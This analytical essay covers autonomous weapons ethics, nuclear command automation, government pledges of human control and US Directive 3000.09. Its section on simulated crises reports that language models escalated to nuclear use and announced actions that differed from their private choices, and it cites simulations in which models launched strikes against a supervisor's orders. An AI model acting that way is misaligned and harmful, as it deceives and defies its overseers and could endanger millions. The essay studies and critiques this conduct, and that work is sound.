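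Heyns asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, including enemy soldiers, even if they could comply with the law and would save lives on average. If so, no technical success could justify using them. He thought that a human being has to make the decision and bear the moral burden of each life lost. Machines "lack morality and mortality", he wrote in the report, and so should not have power over life and death. In later work he added that a person targeted by a machine becomes an object to destroy and cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity.

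Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reviews these claims and a distinction between two kinds. Some concern the duty of the person who kills to base the act on human judgement, and others concern the right of the person killed not to die by a process that cannot recognise the value of a life. Heyns makes both kinds of claim, and also argues that autonomous weapons compromise the dignity of the people in whose name an army uses them.

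One objection is that a shell or a mine understands nothing either, and few people think that artillery violates the dignity of the soldiers it kills. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a gunner, or whoever gave the gunner the target, has decided to attack those soldiers, whereas nobody has decided to attack the particular person an autonomous weapon selects. They can accept the comparison with mines, and Heyns says that the lack of human deliberation was among the reasons states banned landmines.

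That answer changes the argument, however, because the wrong now lies in the absence of a person who considered this victim, rather than in the machine's inability to understand, which a shell shares. Such a person can be absent from artillery attacks too, for instance when a battery shells a wood because enemy soldiers are probably somewhere in it. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, tried to distinguish autonomous weapons from accepted ones by arguing that autonomous weapons fail to convey a respect for the enemy that accepted weapons can convey. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) that the distinction is illusory. They seem right about shelling the wood, though less clearly so about a sniper.

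Simpson and Müller add that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. They predict that the horror of being killed by a robot will fade as robots become familiar, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. But people's reactions to checkout machines are a poor guide to how they will feel about weapons.

Another objection to the dignity argument is that potential victims might prefer to face machines. If villagers could choose between attacks by pilots that would probably kill ten of them and attacks by machines that would probably kill six, many would surely choose the machines. If dignity is each villager's own right, it is hard to see why they should not be allowed to waive it for a better chance of living. If dignity belongs to humanity as a whole, the villagers cannot waive it, but then upholding it may mean that four more of them die for a principle they reject.

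In a 2016 essay, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher ties dignity to a short list of individual rights, including freedom from severe humiliation and from being used merely as a means, and denies that it belongs to the species. On this view, autonomous weapons threaten the dignity of civilians mainly by making them live in dread, and remotely controlled missiles and drones can do the same. Sharkey replies that each decision to let a machine kill might violate the dignity of the individual victim, an argument that doesn't depend on the species having dignity.

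Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons but concludes that dignity is not the best argument for one. She is more convinced by the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. In her view, autonomous weapons do offend against dignity, but so do other weapons, and people disagree about what dignity means. When a South Korean university promised to do no research "counter to human dignity", it was unclear whether this excluded all military work or only weapons without meaningful human control.

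In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that autonomous killing dehumanises the people who use the weapons as well as their targets, because it turns killing into an authorised routine and erodes moral restraint. This is partly a prediction about behaviour, unlike the claim that a machine's victim suffers a special wrong, so researchers could look for evidence of it in units that use such weapons.

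### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related claim in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules for a machine to follow, and that even a machine that always made the right choice would not make it for the right reasons. They give the example of a racist soldier who joins the army to kill people of an ethnicity he hates, but takes care to kill only lawful targets. Many people would object to sending him, even though a decent soldier would have killed the same people. They argue that if the soldier's reasons matter, it should also matter that a machine cannot act for moral reasons at all.

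The analogy is imperfect, since the soldier's reasons are bad and the machine has none. People may be disturbed by his hatred rather than by his lack of a good motive. Purves and colleagues also claim only that the machine's lack of reasons counts against using autonomous weapons, so saving enough lives could outweigh it.

Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) rejects both this argument and Sparrow's, and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. In a blog post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Robillard writes that there are no killer robots, "just us". If the weapon only carries out choices that people made when they designed and launched it, those people's reasons are the ones to judge. A commander who launches it to stop an invasion may have excellent reasons for attacking a kind of target in a certain area, but Purves and colleagues could ask whether those are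 reasons for killing a particular person. The dispute about dignity also depended on how specific a human decision to kill has to be.

### The Martens clause and public opinion

Campaigners connect these moral arguments to the law through the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under its modern version, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants whom no treaty rule covers. Heyns takes the clause to prohibit weapons that offend the public conscience. Other lawyers treat it as a guide to interpreting existing rules, or as a reminder that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty mentions it. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not find them unlawful in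 every circumstance.

Public opinion matters if public conscience can make a weapon illegal. In a December 2018 Ipsos poll in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of respondents opposed using autonomous weapons in war and 22% supported it. Among opponents, 66% said that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% said that the weapons would be unaccountable. The arguments from dignity and responsibility therefore both seem to have wide appeal.

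A question like this does not mention the enemy's weapons or the alternatives. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz used two survey experiments on Americans to test whether such details affect public support. Respondents were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if they had reason to fear that other countries or armed groups would develop them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect US troops.

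In experiments on Americans published in 2022 and 2024, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended heavily on how error-prone the weapons seemed compared with those operated by people. The later study, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, also examined concerns about responsibility and dignity. It found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

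These experiments cast doubt on whether the polls reveal a fixed moral conviction. Someone who tells a pollster that machines should never kill, but accepts them once they make fewer mistakes, may object mainly to the mistakes. But the respondents were Americans judging imaginary wars, and few of them had reason to imagine being the target. The clause does not refer to the conscience of one country, and people in Zaporizhzhia or Gaza might answer differently. An enemy's weapons also do not change what a machine does to the person it kills, so opinion that shifts when an enemy arms itself is a questionable guide to conscience.

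## Nuclear and other strategic decisions

Nobody can approve an automated nuclear launch system the way regulators can license a drug, and perhaps a munition, by counting failures and withdrawing the product if there are too many. The launch system's first failure could kill millions of people, and the enemy might retaliate before anyone found the fault. There is also no record to learn from, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war.

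The argument for human control over nuclear and other strategic decisions rests mainly on the risk of one irreversible mistake and the speed at which two automated opponents could escalate. It would apply even to a machine that was better than people at telling soldiers from civilians.

### A small risk over fifty years

Suppose a state automates its response to missile warnings, and the system has a 1% chance each year of launching on a false alarm. The chance that it goes 50 years without a mistaken launch is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one in that time is about 40%.

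| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Chance of at least one in 50 years | Years without a mistake needed to be 95% confident that the risk is this low |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 30,000 |

The last column shows why operating experience cannot confirm that the risk is low enough. Engineers would have to watch the system run for about 3,000 years to confirm a yearly risk of 0.1%. They could test it on millions of simulated alarms instead, but these would contain only the faults that somebody had thought of.

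The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, but it would be higher in a crisis and might fall as engineers fixed faults. The same calculation can be applied to human control. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have faced each other with nuclear weapons since 1949 without a mistaken launch, but 77 such years are compatible with a yearly risk of almost 4%. This record is reassuring, but it does not prove that human control is safe.

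### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. By his own account in David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), he reasoned that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust.

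*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the Petrov case as evidence that human judgement has prevented catastrophic escalation, and warns that such moments may be lost as militaries rely more on AI for early warning. But nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. He had no authority to launch anything, and Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that a decision to launch would have required confirmation from several systems.

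The Petrov case is better evidence about warning systems. The software was wrong for a reason its designers had not foreseen, and Petrov corrected it by considering how a real attack would probably start, which the software did not take into account. A programmer who had foreseen the problem could have written a rule to ignore attacks by fewer than, say, 20 missiles, but an enemy who learned of the rule could have exploited it. People don't always improve on the machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner although their ship's system had more accurate information than they did.

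### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also built a system, called Perimeter, to ensure that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. It went on duty in 1985. Hoffman describes how it worked, relying partly on Valery Yarynich, an officer who had helped to develop it:

1. In a crisis, the leadership could activate the system in advance.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and seismic shocks.
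3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the high command.
4. If there had been explosions and the high command was silent, a small crew in a deep bunker could fire command rockets.
5. These rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats Perimeter, the Soviet system often called the "dead hand", as a precedent for automating launch decisions. It seems to be only a partial precedent. According to Hoffman, the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, so the documented system left the last step to the bunker crew. But if their leaders had already given permission and their instruments indicated explosions, the crew would have had little left to decide. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in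 service, but its present design is secret.

Yarynich thought the system made war less likely because leaders who knew retaliation was assured could wait to see whether a warning was real, instead of launching before the missiles arrived. Whether or not he was right, the effect of automation depends on what triggers it. A reflection from a cloud could trigger a system that responds to warnings, but not one that waits for nuclear explosions.

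### When both sides automate

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that President Kennedy and his advisers held about 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Automation could remove the time for such deliberation. In a hypothetical example, two navies program their defences to answer any hostile act within 20 seconds, each time with something slightly stronger. Ten such steps, from jamming a radar to striking a naval base on the mainland, would take at most 200 seconds. A defence minister who takes five minutes to reach would hear about the crisis after the base had been hit.

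Neither navy intended this. Each tested its own system, perhaps thoroughly, but neither could test it against the other's secret software. Programmers could build in pauses or require a person's approval above a certain step. But a navy that pauses while its opponent doesn't may lose ships, so each has a reason to remove its own pauses unless it can trust or verify the other's.

AI may also increase the pressure to act early even if nobody automates a launch. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence could reveal the positions of missiles and submarines that states now rely on to survive a first strike. A government that fears losing its arsenal has a stronger reason to use it at the first warning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

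### Language models in simulated crises

Since no real data exist on how large language models behave in a crisis, researchers have used wargames to study them. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models act as the governments of eight invented countries. They ran ten simulations per model in each of three scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to a policy brief on the study from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The most escalatory model was the only one that had not been trained with human feedback, a standard method of making models behave as people want.

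Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams facing the same choices. The scenario had no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

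Those models are long out of date. In Payne's study, published in February 2026, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games across seven scenarios. Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then privately chose an action that could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

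At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it reached at least a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
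| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then near the end chose a large nuclear campaign that it described as controlled and strictly limited. Payne concludes that a model can look safe under one kind of time pressure and become dangerous under another. He notes, however, that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he could not fully isolate their effect.

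In about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

The figures for all-out war need more caution because Payne's program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. It caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, so only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its mocking title from this ratio of two accidental wars to one deliberate war. Real accidents can also delay or prevent an attack, but the program did not simulate accidents of that kind.

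### Do the models escalate, or the games?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games in which models played out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, writing their own moves instead of picking them from a list. The models found a way out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game led to nuclear use. They suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets, but say they ran each version too few times to prove it.

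Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look to the training data to explain why models escalate. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it. Officials' private doubts rarely appear in writing that a model could learn from. Payne suggests that training with human feedback encourages escalation, and Panda and Reddie find this plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with Rivera's finding that the one model without such training escalated most.

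Jensen and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, published in August 2026. They gave 151 scenarios written by experts to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several from China. They varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 questions, and each model answered every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

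Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of these answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use.

The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

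Part of the gap between nuclear use in 95% of games and in under 2% of answers arises because each game involves many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each of those 31 or so decisions had carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, Gemini's rate in the later study, about 45% of games would have included it. The rest of the gap probably comes from features that single questions lack, such as an opponent who retaliates and a score that a model can lose. A low rate per decision is therefore not very reassuring if a system will make many decisions.

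### Advice and delegated authority

A game in which models play the leaders tests something like delegated authority. A single deliberate all-out war in such a game is enough to show that a model can make a disastrous choice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes other simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Such results are a good reason not to give these models launch authority. They can't show how often a model would fail in a real crisis, because the results depend so much on the objective and the deadline.

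These studies are less informative about advice, which is the more likely use. A leader might ignore a model's proposal to threaten a nuclear strike, or might consider the threat only because the model listed it. None of the experiments included a leader who made a decision after receiving a model's advice. The questions that Jensen and colleagues set come closest, because military staffs also prepare a fixed set of options for a commander to compare. The instability that Jensen and colleagues found would matter there, because two officers who asked the same model the same question could bring their president opposite recommendations.

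Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, and Lamparth's comparison used older models and did not involve nuclear weapons. So the evidence does not establish whether current models would advise more aggressively than people. Any comparison of advisers would also leave out much of the real system. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of nuclear command during a real crisis.

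### The case for an automatic deterrent

Some strategists think that relying too much on human decisions is dangerous. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between the warning of an attack and its arrival. A US president might soon have too little time to learn of an attack, choose a response and send the order. An enemy who noticed this might be tempted to strike first and destroy the leadership. They suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system to detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made beforehand.

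On this view, people would still make the decision, but calmly and in advance. An automatic response could also be a better deterrent because nobody could lose their nerve. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible for this reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also grants that delegating to AI could lead to more rational decisions.

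One reply is that deterrence does not require retaliation within minutes. A state with missile submarines hidden at sea can absorb an attack, find out who launched it and respond hours later. This argument is strong for the United States, although it would weaken if AI made submarines easier to find. It is much weaker for a state with a small arsenal on land.

Automating the response to a warning would also remove the human check where the information is least reliable. Shorter warning times make this worse because they leave less time to check one sensor against another. An enemy or a third party might also break into the system or feed it false data. When asked about the proposal, Jack Shanahan, the general who then led the Pentagon's AI centre, supported military AI in general but not in nuclear command.

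A state that fears losing its leaders has options besides letting software launch on a warning. It can give deputies authority to act if the president dies, protect its communications, or build a system like Perimeter, which had a human crew and was designed to act only after nuclear explosions. Giving more people launch authority also means that more people could misuse it. Lowther and McGiffin's argument therefore supports building command systems that survive an attack better than it supports letting a machine judge whether one has begun.

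### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in a joint paper of August 2022 for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, committing to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover the analysts and warning systems that leaders rely on to learn what is happening. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated that it would keep a human in the loop for both informing and executing the president's decisions.

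Other statements are narrower or vaguer. Britain had earlier promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. Russia reported in 2026 that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, and China wrote in 2025 that humans must bear ultimate responsibility. Pakistan supports the principle. India told the UN in October 2026 that humans should take the decision, but admitted that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

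On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that the official Chinese summary echoed the White House's wording. The affirmation was the first such step between the two countries, but it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. On other military uses of AI, the leaders spoke of developing the technology prudently and responsibly.

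Congress wrote a version of the principle into section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025. The section declares as US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. According to the summary in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of a database of AI laws, AI also should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter how the military validates command messages. The campaign group Encode, which helped develop the section, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. The section is part of a statute, but its heading calls it a "Sense of Congress" and it uses the words "should not", so it is closer to a statement of principle than a prohibition.

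In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanding human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, not only the launch. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution does not bind states. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for it in committee, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, and RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026) notes that the remaining nuclear-armed states abstained. Three of the governments that did not support the resolution had already made a similar promise themselves.

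At a meeting in early December 2026, 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for such weapons to remain fully under human control, ETV Bharat reports. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

A clause in the Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would go further than section 1638 by setting a binding rule. It would prohibit the US military from using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The bill does not include a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

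Its prospects are uncertain. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The Senate bill had not advanced when Congress adjourned at the end of September.

The newest commitment is also the least documented. After presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called on the two countries to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*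 (2026). Neither government has published a text of the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance.

### A launch that would keep the promises

In a hypothetical crisis, software that analyses satellite data falsely reports, with 90% confidence, that an enemy has launched 200 missiles. A second program compares possible responses and ranks three nuclear options highest. The president, who has six minutes to decide, reads a one-page summary and chooses the second option. Officers confirm the order and turn their keys.

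A human made the decision and humans carried it out, so this launch would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, section 1638 and the Senate clause. But the software supplied the reason for attacking and the attack options, and automation bias would make both harder to question in six minutes. In 1983 Petrov made his judgement at the warning stage, before any leader had a decision to make. A state could replace a person in Petrov's role with software and still keep a promise that covers only the launch.

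| Commitment | Launch decision | Warning, planning and targeting | Conventional war | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes, if "critical to informing" the decision | No | Political promise |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Political promise |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Human action in carrying it out | Allows AI in early warning | No | Policy in a US statute |
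| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes, within command, control and communications | No | Not binding |
| Senate nuclear clause, fiscal 2027 | Yes | No ban on AI in targeting | No | Not passed |
| Trump–Xi talks, 2026 | Presumably, as a "major" operation | Unknown | "Major" operations, by the US account | No published text |

The 2022 paper and the UN resolution come closest to closing the gap, but the three governments did not define which actions are critical or what control over them involves. An officer who reads a computer's assessment aloud to the president might count as a human in the loop for "informing" the decision. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states have no shared understanding of terms such as "human control" and "human-in-the-loop". The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting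 the principle into practice. Within weeks of the Biden–Xi statement, Saltini and Pan argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that managing the risks of AI in nuclear command takes more than a human in the loop.

A useful definition of human control would probably have to cover particular tasks. Governments could promise, for example, that at least two independent kinds of sensor must support a warning, that an officer can see the raw data behind it, and that staff always offer a non-nuclear option. Militaries could adopt such rules and still use AI in early warning, where it might help detect false alarms as well as real attacks. But outsiders would find it very hard to verify compliance, because states keep their command systems secret.

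### Conventional war and cyber operations

Most wars begin without nuclear weapons, and the commitments barely cover them. Only Bessent's account of the Trump–Xi talks covers a decision to start a conventional war, and it does not specify which operations are "major" or whether "involved" means that a person decides or merely takes part. Russia and China have also spoken of human control over AI-enabled weapons in general, which is different from human control over the decision to go to war.

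None of the commitments clearly covers cyber operations. The closest text is Gillibrand's separate proposal, the U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), which lists cyber operations, nuclear command and urgent military decision support among the "high-consequence" uses of AI it would regulate. Leaving cyber operations out of the commitments could matter for nuclear weapons too. If an automated cyber operation disabled a network that carried both ordinary military messages and nuclear warnings, the other side might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack, even though no machine had made a decision about nuclear weapons.

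## Human control in military doctrine and national law

The main US policy on autonomous weapons also leaves out cyber operations, but it is far more detailed than any promise about nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is about two dozen pages long. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It is an internal order that binds the US armed forces, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

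### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires engineers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve each attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Many people believe that the directive requires a human in the loop, though the word "loop" does not appear in it. Officials have encouraged this belief. In 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

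The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find them, rank them and time the shot. The directive defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does. One subtype is the operator-supervised weapon, which a person on the loop can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the particular target or group of targets, such as a specific formation of tanks. A weapon that attacks any tank of a chosen model in a valley is autonomous, because the operator has selected only a type of target. A homing missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that its seeker will detect only the intended target.

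Every weapon the directive covers must complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. A small search box is safer than a large one because of these same limits, but the directive sets no maximum time or area.

The directive requires testers to try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and to look for unanticipated behaviour. After software changes, they must check that critical safety features still work. The directive sets no permissible error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

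Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
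2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against very fast or massed attacks.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The last three exemptions apply only if the weapon attacks materiel, meaning equipment. No exemption therefore covers a lethal autonomous weapon that targets people, but the directive does not forbid such a weapon. Equipment may have people inside, as the aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 did, so the limit to materiel protects people less than it seems to.

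The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The judgment standard, the testing duties and the separate legal review still apply, but senior officials no longer check that the military has met them. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send a new notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

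The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or unarmed platforms. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, including most decision-support software. The senior review would probably not have applied to the strike on the school at Minab. The Tomahawk counts as a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive because people chose the site, and Maven, which helps staff manage targets, is not a weapon.

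### Two invented weapons

Suppose the navy wants a gun to protect a supply ship from attack drones. Sailors switch it on when drones approach, the gun selects and shoots at them, and a sailor can stop it at any moment. The gun is autonomous, but the second exemption covers it because the ship has a crew, a sailor supervises the gun and the targets are equipment. The navy still has to test the gun, train the crew, obtain a legal review and document why the exemption applies. If a captain later wanted the gun to fire automatically at enemy swimmers, that use would need senior approval because swimmers are not equipment.

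The army wants a drone that searches four square kilometres for up to half an hour and attacks people carrying rifles. The drone has no radio link after launch. No exemption applies, so the army submits its plans before formal development.

The reviewers must first verify that a commander can exercise appropriate judgment over the drone's use of force. The army says the commander does this by studying the area and choosing when to launch. The reviewers must also verify that the drone will stay within its limits. Without a radio link, it cannot receive instructions, so it must end the mission by itself if something goes wrong. The design must account for risks to people who are not targets, such as a farmer with a hunting rifle, and lawyers must complete a preliminary review.

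Before fielding the drone, the army has to show that it has tested the drone under realistic conditions, that operators understand its limits and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. The final legal review may be the hardest part, because sensors have difficulty recognising surrender. But the directive does not specify what share of surrendering soldiers the drone may fail to recognise in tests, so one set of officials could approve it with an error rate of 1% and another could refuse it at 0.1%.

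Under the directive, the drone counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if an operator picks out a particular squad on video and the drone can attack only that squad. If the army fields the original version and then retrains it to find mortar crews in towns, the targets and surroundings probably differ enough to require both reviews again. If a war breaks out before the first review, the deputy secretary can waive the whole process.

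### What changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that, as Basumallik and colleagues note, accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" as smaller than those of moving too slowly. It also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, a phrase central to the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum did not amend Directive 3000.09, but it made the directive more important because no US statute bans autonomous weapons as such. A company that agrees to any lawful use is therefore relying largely on a policy that the Pentagon can change or waive.

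In April the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop and envisions future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe present practice, but the doctrine allows for it to change.

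President Trump then ordered Hegseth, in a national security memorandum of 5 June, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the memorandum's stated aims include keeping up with AI's capabilities and adopting systems that respect the chain of command. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared the department would change the policy without thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who led the 2023 revision, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

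By early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the new directive, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of any change, but does not require it to inform the public.

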